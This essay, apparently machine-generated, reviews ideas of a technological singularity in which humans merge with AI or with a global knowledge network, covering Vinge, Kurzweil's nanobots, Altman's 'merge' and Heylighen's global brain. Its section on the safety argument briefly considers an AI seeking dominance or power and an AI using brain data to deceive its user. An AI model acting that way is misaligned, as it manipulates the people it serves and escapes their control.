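# The technological singularity as a merging of humanity with a global knowledge network, and the human problems to be solved first

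## The singularity, the global knowledge network and what merging means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast for people today to predict. In the best-known version, machines reach that intelligence and leave people behind. Some writers instead expect people, computers and the world's stored knowledge to join into one worldwide intelligence, with humanity part of whatever comes next. That expectation draws on the history of machines that design better machines and the older history of attempts to gather everything people know into a single store that anyone can use.

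### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. The fraction 1/x, for instance, grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero and has no value at zero. The word entered the discussion of technology through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the theory of computing. His friend Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about technology speeding up until it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as before. This one-sentence remark comes right after von Neumann's worry that people might some day stop caring about science, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

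The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. He guessed that it would run on vast artificial neural circuitry. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later laid out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that is better than people at every such activity can design a better machine than people could. Since people designed the first machine, the second will be better than the first. The same reasoning applies to each new machine, provided each one does what it is capable of doing, and Good called the resulting series of improvements the intelligence explosion.

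Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and either could happen without the other. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, speed would become infinite within four years. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers acknowledges, but human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limit, so computers could become much faster than brains before progress stalled.

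Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, but he was wrong about the date. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" for this kind of event in a 1983 opinion piece and brought it to a wider public ten years later with a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated superhuman intelligence as the essential feature. He thought fast progress without it would only produce technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that people were already in the singularity, though he described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. By Vinge's definition, Altman is right only if greater-than-human intelligence is already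 driving the change.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers could "wake up" and outthink people. Large computer networks could "wake up" together with their users. People could become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Finally, biologists could improve the human intellect directly.

The computer that becomes superhuman on its own is Good's machine, and it does not include people. The other three routes keep people in the result. In the network, each person is one part among millions, and only the whole is superhuman. A close interface with a computer or a better brain makes the individual superhuman. Biological improvement alone is not merging, because it does not connect people to machines, but it is another way for them to keep up.

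Vinge called the work on interfaces and networks "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably a much easier route than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He wanted mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, office networks that made a team more effective than its members, and above all a serious effort to use the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought this last project was moving fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else did. He had modest evidence for this view. Volunteers on Usenet, an early Internet discussion system, helped the people who ran computers so much that he doubted the machines could have been kept going without them.

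The claim about the easier road now looks doubtful, because the systems behind Altman's remark are AI models, not people with better interfaces. Still, engineers train those models on text that millions of people wrote, so the distinction between a machine that becomes superintelligent alone and a network that does so with its users is less clear than Vinge's list suggests.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, because people would take part in it, but he ended up unsure. One of his readers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one grown from a human core. An Internet that wakes up would include everyone, which addresses the worry about an elite, but he conceded that it too could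 look like a nightmare. Very fast links between minds would allow parts of a self to be copied and combined, and he did not think existing ideas of good and evil, which assume separate and lasting minds, would fit such a world.

### The shared store of knowledge

The second history, that of the global brain, has no single founder. The global brain is the network of all people, computers and stored knowledge, seen as one system that processes information and solves problems. The standard survey is *Conceptions of a Global Brain* by Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in complex systems). Heylighen calls the term a metaphor and stresses that no person, organization or machine controls the network. He sorts earlier writers into three traditions.

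Organicism treats society as a living body. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that a society grows, its parts come to depend on one another, and it outlives its members as a body outlives its cells. But he also argued that consciousness is concentrated in one organ in an animal, while in a society it stays spread among the members. If he was right, there is no larger mind for anyone to merge into, only many well-connected people. Organicism has also been used politically. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that the hands must not rise against the rest of the body. Heylighen complains that organicists overlook conflict and so tend to defend whatever order already exists.

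Encyclopedism, the effort to build a universal store of knowledge, runs from the French *Encyclopedia* of 1751–1772 to Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of documentation, who in 1935 imagined people calling up any passage on a screen from an armchair. The novelist H. G. Wells gave the idea its best-known form. He complained that universities and scientists had less influence on events than one stubborn newspaper owner. *World Brain* (Wells, 1938) proposed a permanent encyclopedia whose editors would continually revise it as they received, sorted and summarized knowledge from every research institution in the world. It "might have the form of a network" and need not be in one building. Microfilm copies in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa would protect it against war. Wells expected this "complete planetary memory for all mankind" to bring peace by giving everyone the same facts and a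 common purpose.

He rejected any "knowledge dictatorship" but wanted an intellectual authority strong enough to direct collective life. He deliberately kept its constitution vague because he feared fixing it too early.

Heylighen considers Wikipedia, which had more than three million articles in English by 2010, close to the memory that Wells and Otlet had in mind, but far from a brain that acts on its own. World peace has not followed, which is some evidence against Wells but not a clean test, because he never expected the encyclopedia to bring peace by itself. He also wanted schools rebuilt to give every child 2,400 hours of factual teaching (six hours a week, forty weeks a year, for ten years), and that has not happened. Heylighen's own criticism is that the tradition relies too much on planning, when the world's knowledge changes too fast and depends too much on context for anyone to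 unify it from a center.

Emergentism is the most ambitious of the three, and the least exact. Its adherents expect a higher level of consciousness to arise once people have enough connections. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French paleontologist and Jesuit priest, held that evolution raises complexity and consciousness together, and that both depend on the number of connections between parts. In his account, the biosphere, the layer of life on Earth, is followed by what he called the noosphere, a worldwide layer of thought and communication. As the noosphere grows denser, people find it harder to think or act except collectively, until they form a kind of super-consciousness. By the early 1950s he was drawing attention to radio, television and "those astounding electronic computers" as part of this development, according to *Mind and Philosophy*, a piece on the Techgnosis website. He began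 *The Formation of the Noosphere* by assuring readers that his account did not replace the theological one, but the Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955.

Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, simplified Teilhard's philosophy in a 1982 book and coined the phrase "global brain" for it. He emphasized people's inner lives and recommended meditation as a way for them to work together more deeply. He and, later, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress also argued that because a brain has about ten billion neurons and the Earth will soon have about ten billion people, a new level of organization should appear if communication is fast enough. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy. The accepted figure for neurons is now closer to 100 billion, and even matching numbers would not explain how or why the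 new level forms. He suspects the whole tradition of wishful thinking.

Vinge's idea of a waking network belongs to both histories. He described the Internet as a planetary data processor that includes millions of intelligent agents, its users. The computer scientist Valentin Turchin had reached a similar idea from the other history in 1977, when he predicted that people would join into one global being through direct connections between their nervous systems. Turchin called such a step a metasystem transition, in which separate units come under shared control and form a new whole, as cells did when they became animals. Heylighen's theory builds on this concept.

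### Three degrees of merging

Merging means joining human minds to machine intelligence, and it comes in degrees.

The loosest sense of merging is constant use of devices. A driver who follows a phone's directions every day and could no longer find the way without them has merged with the phone in this sense. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider (1960) foresaw something similar, a "very close coupling" in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. A person who asks an AI system which goals to set has already gone beyond that division of labor.

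Implants are closer. A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. The most familiar related device is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical pulses for the hearing nerve, though it is a borderline case because its electrodes do not reach the brain. Vinge thought that reading even 100 bits per second directly from the brain would greatly help a stroke patient who otherwise had to work through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second. He thought it would be vastly harder to add a fast channel to those the brain already has, and speculated that the connection might have to be in place while the brain was still forming in the embryo.

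The closest degree of merging is uploading, which means copying or transferring a person's mind into a computer. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two ways this might happen. Machines could gradually replace parts of the brain, or they could scan the brain and load the result into a computer. Nobody has done either. Uploading resembles moving everything from an old phone to a new one. The old phone still works, and nobody minds leaving it in a drawer, but somebody might mind if the original were a person.

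How closely a person connects is separate from what the person connects to. Someone could have an implant that links only to a private AI system and shares nothing with anyone, while someone typing corrections into Wikipedia on an ordinary keyboard is already part of the global brain, at the loosest degree. Arguments about merging go wrong when they confuse how closely people connect with what they connect to, because an implant can make one person cleverer without making humanity more united.

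### People issues

"People issues" are the social and ethical conditions that various writers consider necessary before merging is safe, such as cooperation, fair access, consent, privacy and sound judgment. Wells wrote that "mental and moral adaptation" was lagging dreadfully behind the change in people's circumstances. Vinge worried about an amplified elite and about inherited competitiveness. Heylighen points to free riders, who profit from other people's efforts and give nothing back. He notes that evolution has only rarely turned competing units into cooperating wholes, because each time the cooperators needed some control that stopped others from exploiting them. He concludes that humanity is not yet a single organism and that serious obstacles remain.

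People who say that humanity must sort out its problems may mean any of three things, and they often do not say which.

Solving a human problem "first" may mean solving it *before* merging, because afterwards it will be too late. Consent is the clearest case, since a patient cannot meaningfully consent to an implant after the surgeon has put it in. "First" may also mean developing the remedy *alongside* the technology. Vinge hoped ethics would develop this way. He saw only glimmerings of the rules that joined minds would need, and expected research on amplification and fast communication to help people understand them better. Or it may mean solving the problem *by means of* merging, or at least by means of the network. Wells saw the World Brain as the cure for humanity's slowness to adapt, so waiting for people to adapt before building it would defeat its purpose.

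The same problem can't be solved both before people merge with the network and by means of the merging, but a writer can consistently want consent settled first and expect the network to improve cooperation later. A writer who wants a problem solved first needs to explain how people would solve it without new tools, after failing to for a very long time. If the network is supposed to solve the problem, the writer needs to explain why a quarrelsome species would build a network that resolves its quarrels instead of amplifying them. Vinge saw this difficulty in his own proposal for software to help teams think together. He meant it for technical work and warned that in a political meeting it would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

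### Four positions and five questions

Writers on merging fall roughly into four camps. Some, most famously the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect each person to become more intelligent by merging with machines. Others, including Heylighen, expect the network itself to become the higher intelligence, with people as its parts. A third group may welcome the merger but wants people to solve the human problems first. Critics such as the philosopher Susan Schneider argue against merging.

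Five questions divide them:

- Can engineers connect brains to computers well enough to matter?
- Do connected people think better together than they do apart?
- Does the person survive the merger, or does something else take that person's place?
- Who controls the connection?
- Must people solve the human problems before the technology arrives?

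## The case for merging people with machines one by one

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor of the first machine that read print aloud to blind people, expects people to have superintelligence inside their own heads. It would extend each person's mind, so nobody would have to compete with AI. He came to this view gradually. His 1980s book ended with the prospect of machines matching human intelligence sometime between 2020 and 2050, and he didn't start asking what would happen after that until the next decade. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have also argued for merging, but mainly because they fear what will happen to people who stay separate from AI.

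### From the bloodstream to the cloud

Kurzweil's mechanism has changed little since his 2001 talk for the website Edge. Billions of nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, enter the bloodstream without surgery and reach the brain through its capillaries, where they interact with nearby neurons. In a 2006 magazine article, which appears with replies from other futurists in Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, Kurzweil adds that the nanobots will communicate with one another. They could therefore link neurons that have no natural connection, or break a natural connection by stopping a neuron from firing.

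In an interview excerpted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Kurzweil says the nanobots' most important job will be to connect the top layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of the higher-order thinking, to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls the additions "virtual neurons". He expects the extra layers to allow thoughts more abstract than anyone can have now.

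The biological part of such a mind stays the same size while the rest grows. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) estimates that connections between neurons perform about 200 operations a second, at least a million times slower than electronics. Evolution will not speed them up soon, but the same money buys more computing every year, so he expects the machine part of each person's intelligence to predominate in the 2030s.

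The last step is communication from brain to brain. Kurzweil pointed out in 2001 that he could not download his knowledge of French to someone else, whereas one machine can copy what another has learned. With nanobots in every brain and a wireless link between them, people could download skills too. They could also send one another their sensations and emotions, which he illustrates with the film *Being John Malkovich*. This network would resemble the global brain, except that in his version it serves the individuals who use it.

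A phone already gives access to most of what people know, but Kurzweil argues that a connection in the head would be faster. In a 2024 interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, *The Man Who Predicted AGI Decades Ago*, he said that looking something up can take 10 or 20 seconds, and that he wants the answer to pop up the way a memory does.

The least detailed part of the account is how a nanobot inside a blood vessel would read and change neurons outside it. In 2001 Kurzweil said that animal experiments had already shown the basic idea to be feasible. In September 2026 he became product and vision advisor to Subsense, a California startup still testing its technology in mice, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then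 use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company showed a non-working mock-up of the cap. These particles are much simpler than Kurzweil's nanobots because the cap controls them. Kurzweil said at the event that "ultimately we want to merge" the smartphone with the brain, which by his own schedule should happen in the 2030s.

### The dates

In 2005 Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and put the Singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in that year alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In his 2006 article he expected the most important breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, human-level AI in 2029, and nanobots that expand the mind in about 2030. In the 2024 book he expects AI to pass the Turing test (conversing by text so well that judges cannot tell it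 from a person) by 2029, the neocortex to be linked to the cloud in the 2030s, and minds to grow "many millions-fold" by 2045.

Kurzweil's two main dates have therefore not changed. He told Science Friday in 2024 that he was keeping 2045, and in September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported that he still stood by his old forecast. He has been less consistent about aging. According to a headline in the 2024 book, diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, meaning that medicine would then add at least a year to their remaining life for every year they live. By June 2026 the date was 2032, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026).

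### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most striking number is that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He derives it from one assumption, that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is 1, it is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its close gives

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

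This is generous, because progress reaches the closing rate only at the very end of each decade. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10,230 years. A rate that rises smoothly is closest to what Kurzweil describes, and it gives

(10 ÷ ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

He also says that the 20th century was worth about 20 years at the rate of 2000, again because he counts at closing rates. In 2001 he put it at 25 years, though his figure for the 21st century was already 20,000. His claim that this century will bring roughly 1,000 times the progress of the last one is sounder, because the ratio is 1,024 by every method of counting if the rate really does double each decade.

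That assumption matters far more than the counting.

| Assumption about the rate of progress | Opening rates | Smooth rise | Closing rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 years | 10,230 | 14,800 | 20,460 |
| Doubles every 10 years until 2050, then stays level | 1,910 | 2,050 | 2,220 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 620 | 890 | 1,240 |
| Never changes | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the rate of progress doubles every 20 years instead of every 10, the century's total falls to about a sixteenth. With a smooth ten-year doubling, half of the century's progress comes in the 2090s. By 2026, a ten-year doubling should have produced about 73 years' worth of progress, and a twenty-year doubling about 42. Finding out which is right would require measuring progress in general, and there is no agreed unit for that.

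Kurzweil does have measurements for particular technologies. He says that his 2005 book contains more than forty graphs of exponential growth in information technologies, and that sequencing HIV took 14 years while sequencing the SARS virus took only 31 days. He extends this pattern to progress in general by arguing that everything of value will eventually be information technology. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of his 2024 book, objects that there is "no Moore's Law for tomatoes", since food takes time to grow however fast farmers exchange data. New drugs also still need testing on living bodies. If steps like these set the pace, medicine will not speed up a thousandfold just because computing does.

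### How the predictions have done

Kurzweil's computing forecasts are the easiest to check. In 2005 he said that by 2020 about $1,000 would buy 10 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain. In the 2024 interview he put the best chip of that year at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 500 trillion for $1,000. By his own figures, computing was still about twenty times too expensive four years after the deadline, and adjusting for inflation since 2005 narrows the gap only somewhat. He had assumed that computing per dollar would double every year. In the 2024 book he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and says that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 262,000 by 2023. Kurzweil was right that exponential growth would continue, but an error of a few months in the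 doubling time compounded into a large shortfall over two decades.

He did worse on biology and nanotechnology. In 2005 he thought it conservative to expect effective models of the entire brain by the mid-2020s, but neuroscientists do not have them. He expected that in the 2010s doctors would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow aging, which they cannot yet do. He also expected tabletop machines in the 2020s that could make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and these do not exist.

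His predictions about AI look much better. He has said since 1999 that machines would reach human level in 2029, and by his account most of the several hundred experts at a Stanford conference around that time expected it to take a century. Today 2029 looks cautious, if anything. But he expected scientists to work out how the brain operates first and then apply its methods to machines, and AI did not arrive that way. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall correctly predicted in Tucker's collection that AI would come well before nanotechnology could scan brains neuron by neuron.

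Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, puts the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions at 86 percent, allowing a year or two of leeway. That average isn't much help here, because merging depends on his forecasts about brains and tiny machines, which have been poor, as well as his forecasts about computing and AI, which have been good.

### The safety argument

Altman's argument does not depend on Kurzweil's nanobots. In *The Merge* (2017) Altman wrote that people could plug electrodes into their brains or simply become "really close friends with a chatbot", and that some kind of merge was probably the best case for humanity. He does not set out the reasoning formally, but it rests on four premises:

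1. People will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first, and probably nobody can stop this.
2. If people and AI remain separate species that both want to be dominant, they will come into conflict.
3. Merging would put them on one team whose members care about each other.
4. People can work out how to merge successfully in time.

If people don't merge with machines, Altman thinks, humanity may be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Musk has used the same image on social media, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. When he presented his brain-implant company Neuralink in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough link to the brain would let them come along.

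Altman argues that nobody can stop AI because any scientific advance eventually happens if the laws of physics allow it. The word "eventually" makes this argument hard to refute but also weak, because a delay of thirty years might be what people need to prepare. Altman now seems to think that the pace is open to choice, since in November 2026 he proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability.

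Conflict isn't certain either. Altman never shows that an AI would want to dominate anything, though he is right that two species will come into conflict if they want something only one can have. An AI might want to dominate if its makers trained it badly or if power helped it reach some other goal. Hall worried in 2006 about AI that developed out of corporate decision systems, with no human values built in. These risks are a reason to take care over what an AI wants, but engineers could do that without connecting anyone to it.

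I find the premise about a single team the weakest of the four, and Altman supplies the best evidence against it.

In 2017 he thought the merge had already begun, because "our phones control us" and social media feeds determine how people feel. He admitted finding it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him to do. A closer connection had given the software more influence over him, and a link into the brain could increase that influence further.

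Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay on technology policy, suggests a better defense. People know much that they can't put into words, and an AI with access to brain data might understand what its user wants better than the user could explain. This would help if the AI already meant well, but an AI that didn't could use the same knowledge to deceive its user.

If machines supply all but a millionth of a merged mind by 2045, as Kurzweil's figures imply, the human part may not be in charge. A small part can direct a much larger whole, as hunger does when it makes a person look for food. But people evolved to respond to hunger, and somebody would have to design the merged mind to respond to its human part in a similar way.

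The expected timing has also changed. In 2006 Kurzweil expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology a few years before human-level AI, so the tools for merging would have been nearly ready when people needed them. He now expects AI to exceed people by 2029 and the link to the cloud to follow in the 2030s. For some years, people without a link would have to live alongside AI smarter than themselves. If they can do that safely, they have less need to merge for protection, and if they can't, the link will come too late. Kurzweil could answer that strong AI will help to design the nanotechnology, a possibility he raised in 2006. People would then be trusting an AI they had not merged with to design the devices for their brains.

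Musk's worry about being left behind holds up against most of these objections because it does not depend on AI being hostile. *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up with the flood of information and invention that AI will release, but it also allows that devices outside the body, or just a better user interface, might be enough. Kurzweil described a much milder form of being left behind in a 2001 talk. He predicted that people who stayed biological would hardly notice the Singularity, because the machines would look to them like "transcendent servants" who met all their needs. Faster brains would not settle the disagreement over whether that is a good life or a comfortable kind of irrelevance.

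### What Altman and Musk say now

Altman now says much less about survival. In August 2025 he told reporters that he "would definitely not sew something to my brain", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. He wanted to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and thought a "read-only" link might be reasonable. Such a link would carry signals out of the brain, but the user would still read or hear the answers. It would replace typing with a much better form of input, which is far less than the extra layers of neocortex Kurzweil describes.

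Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers*, 2026). OpenAI, one of the investors, said in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it invested because such interfaces would give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. The announcement presents them as a step forward in computing, like earlier advances that let people express what they want more directly.

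In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the whole project, traces Altman's statements about the merge. In 2025 Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly", and in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". Torres thinks the second statement is meant to calm the public and that the older ambition remains. That ambition may remain, but the two statements are compatible, since Altman always presented the merge as the alternative to replacement.

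Torres also argues that students are already merging with AI by relying on it to think for them. When Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. This may overstate how common the practice is, since many students could have had the same few classmates in mind. Such dependence still fits Altman's loose definition of a merge, but it does not make students better able to control AI.

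Musk's position has changed less. Torres quotes him as saying the world is in "the very early stages of the singularity", and reports his claim that biological intelligence will soon make up less than 1 percent of all intelligence on Earth. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story written after eight years of reporting on Neuralink, Vance still presents Musk as someone who expects humans and machines to become one. If the 1 percent figure is right, keeping up with machines is more urgent but also much harder.

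### Technology as the answer to human problems

Kurzweil expects the technology to solve most human problems. He says nanotechnology will end poverty and clean up pollution, and falling prices will bring the benefits to everyone. Better medicine, and later nanobots, will protect people from engineered viruses. If someone builds dangerous nanobots, good ones will act as an immune system. When asked in 2005 what would protect people from a pathological AI, he answered "a yet more intelligent AI", and his questioner responded with the old story of the world resting on a turtle that stands on another turtle. He argued similarly to Diamandis in 2024, saying that people who worry about AI's problems forget that the means of solving them will improve too.

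He does not leave everything to progress, and the measures he has supported require people to make decisions before the danger arises. In 2006 he called for much more spending on defenses and for giving up a few especially dangerous things. He and the computer scientist Bill Joy had criticized the online publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome, and he supported a rule against machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

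His answer about war is less convincing. Asked whether war and intolerance might prevent the Singularity, he replied that World War II killed fifty million people and had no effect on the growth of information technology. That is a reason to think the technology will arrive, but the same war produced the atomic bomb, so the example should alarm anyone who fears what a warlike species will do with the technology.

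Altman, by contrast, wrote in a 2017 essay that the merge needed worldwide coordination and that coordination does not happen quickly. He did not say how to achieve it, and he did not expect the merge to provide it.

The philosopher Anna Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, complains that Kurzweil acknowledges moral challenges but treats them as "problems to be engineered away". Her example is his dialogue, near the end of his 2024 book, with Cassandra, an imaginary skeptic named after the prophet whom nobody believed. Kurzweil calmly disposes of her doubts, which makes him look more certain. Sarosiek worries that only the privileged will get the enhancements, and that states or companies with access to neural data could monitor or even rewrite what people experience. She also doubts that more computing brings more wisdom, because morality does not simply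 emerge from a complex system.

Some of her review is now out of date, especially the claim that language models lack common sense. Kurzweil also has a fair reply to the main charge. In the book's introduction, he writes that people must meet "scientific, ethical, social, and political challenges" and that if they fail, "our very survival is in question". He devotes one chapter to jobs and another to peril. Engineering has also removed much suffering that people once considered part of the human condition. He notes in his 2006 article that two centuries earlier, women in Sweden, which then had the longest life expectancy of any country, could expect to live about 35 years, while Japanese women at the time of writing could expect almost 85.

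That reply works best for problems of scarcity, such as hunger and disease, where more and cheaper technology is much of what people need. It does not work nearly as well for privacy or political control. A cheaper and more accurate brain link would benefit more people, but it would also let whoever runs the link see more of what more people are thinking. Falling prices, which Kurzweil relies on, don't solve that problem, so Sarosiek's criticism still applies to privacy and political control.

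## The case that the network itself becomes the higher intelligence

In *Return to Eden?*, Francis Heylighen (2013) argues that the intelligence explosion will spread across all the people and machines that the Internet connects, rather than happen in a single AI system. He expects superintelligence to form between people, not inside each person's head as Kurzweil does, and nobody would need surgery to take part.

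The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) describes much the same future in *Superintelligence*. Early AI systems with general intelligence would work with groups of people and simpler programs, and the network they form, rather than any one program in it, would become superintelligent.

The economist E. Glen Weyl goes further, telling an audience that superintelligence has been here for thousands of years as a collective system that regulates itself (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). In one sense this is clearly right, since no individual could run a city or a postal service. But if a city counts as superintelligent, the singularity happened long ago. To predict a future one, Heylighen needs the stronger claim that the network will soon solve problems no society can solve today.

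### Trails and links

Billions of strangers can't all talk to one another, so Heylighen proposes that they think together through stigmergy, a term from the study of social insects. In stigmergy, one agent changes a shared environment, and the change prompts another agent to act. For example, an ant that finds food leaves a scented trail. Other ants follow the trail and add their own scent if they find food too, so the useful trails grow stronger and the rest fade. The trails give the colony a map that no single ant has.

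In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen says Wikipedia works this way too. A few dozen people from different parts of the world have typically edited an article, he writes, and most have never exchanged a message. Each reacts to the text as the last editor left it. Good passages tend to survive and poor ones tend to disappear. The site stores every old version, so vandals do little lasting damage. Wikipedia's editors also make something new, while ants only rank the routes they already have.

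Heylighen compares people developing ideas on the web to a person taking notes while working on a hard problem. According to one theory of the mind, the brain consists of many specialized modules with few direct connections, and writing a thought down lets the other modules read it and respond. He thinks the web does the same for people, and that the ideas they develop there correspond to the thoughts of a global brain. The comparison explains how a group could reason without a leader, but it gives no reason to think that the group is aware of anything.

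His second mechanism is the strengthening of links with use, as happens between neurons in the brain. In the 1990s Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen proposed rules that would make the web learn in the same way. If many readers went from a page on fevers to one on malaria and then to one on mosquitoes, the web would add a direct link from the first page to the third. Nobody had applied the rules to the whole web when he described them in 2007, but Google's PageRank already did something similar, because it ranked a page by the links to it. Heylighen outlines a later model in *The Global Brain*, in which people and devices pass problems, questions and opportunities along a network, and a link gains weight whenever someone benefits from what it carries.

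Benefit is harder to measure on a website than in an ant colony. An ant trail that leads to no food gets no fresh scent, so the colony's measure of success is fairly reliable. On a website, counting clicks is far easier than telling whether anyone is better off, and a link that people follow compulsively will gain weight just as fast as one that helps them. Whether the network learns anything useful depends on what its designers choose to measure.

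Animals make the trails at first, but once the trails are well worn, they guide the animals' movements. Heylighen expects the Internet to change in the same way, becoming a "mediator" that directs, and eventually controls, people's dealings with one another so that they obstruct each other less. His example is traffic rules, which most drivers are glad to have. Unlike ants, however, Internet users depend on companies for access to their network.

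### Doing more with less

"Ephemeralization" is the architect Buckminster Fuller's word for doing ever more with ever less. Heylighen attributes it to competition, because whoever gets the same result from less time, energy or material tends to win, and others must copy the method or drop out. His best example is communication. A letter of about 10,000 bytes that spent a month on horseback traveled at roughly 0.03 bits per second. A telegraph operator sent about 3 bits per second. By 2007 the best fiber-optic cables carried billions of bits per second, an increase of some 100 billion times in two centuries.

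As communication gets easier, each action reaches more people. Heylighen compares society to a row of billiard balls. If the balls are soft clay, hitting the first barely moves the second, but if they are hard and smooth, a dozen may start rolling. A person who discovers how to avoid the flu could now improve lives everywhere within days. He admits that the discovery is more likely to get buried under less relevant information, because the Internet has grown too fast for good institutions to develop around it. Although information now moves across the Internet with almost no friction, the Internet has done much less to reduce friction between people.

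He expects better technology and better-connected people to speed each other up, and he borrows a model of world population from the anthropologist Andrey Korotayev and colleagues to show how. If *N* is the number of people and *T* the level of technology, then

d*N*/d*t* = *a*(*bT* − *N*)*N*

d*T*/d*t* = *cNT*

The first equation makes the population grow toward the ceiling, *bT*, that technology allows. The second makes technology grow faster when there is more of it to build on and when there are more people to invent things. If the population stays close to its ceiling, *N* is roughly *bT*, and the two equations combine into

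d*N*/d*t* ≈ *cN*²

Ordinary exponential growth has *N* instead of *N*² on the right side of the equation, and *N* doubles at regular intervals. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so *N* becomes infinite on a definite date. The model accounts for over 99 percent of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962.

Then families became smaller and the model stopped working. Heylighen suggests that the growth may have moved from the number of people to their abilities, as better health and education make each person more inventive. That is possible, but he concedes that "human potential" is hard to measure, so the model's close fit is evidence about population, not about the growth in abilities he now needs to predict. The published dates are another reason for caution. He lists forecasts of the singularity that run from 2005 to about 2062. One of them, made in 1960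 by extrapolating population growth, predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. That year is nearly over and this has not happened. Heylighen puts little weight on any exact date.

### From cells to nations

Heylighen uses Turchin's idea of a metasystem transition, the kind of step that turned cells into animals, to explain how people could become parts of something larger. Faster change alone would not do this. He expects the next transition to join all of humanity and its technology.

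In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (2015), Cadell Last, then at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, identifies three precedents in human history, each pairing a new source of energy with a new way of handling information. Language let hunters live in bands and tribes of 100 to 250 people, while other great apes live in groups of 50 at most. Writing let farmers organize kingdoms, and eventually empires of up to 100 million people. The printing press spread the expertise that modern nation-states needed to exploit coal and oil. The Internet and renewable energy could be the next pair and lead to control on a global scale.

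Three cases chosen in hindsight are weak evidence for a general law. Last notes that East Asian printers had movable type by 1041, some four centuries before Gutenberg, yet industry based on fossil fuels spread from England, so an information medium alone evidently isn't enough to bring about industrialization. The precedents are also not very encouraging about consent. By Last's account, the growing farming societies absorbed other groups "willingly or unwillingly", and the earliest written records are largely lists for administration and taxes.

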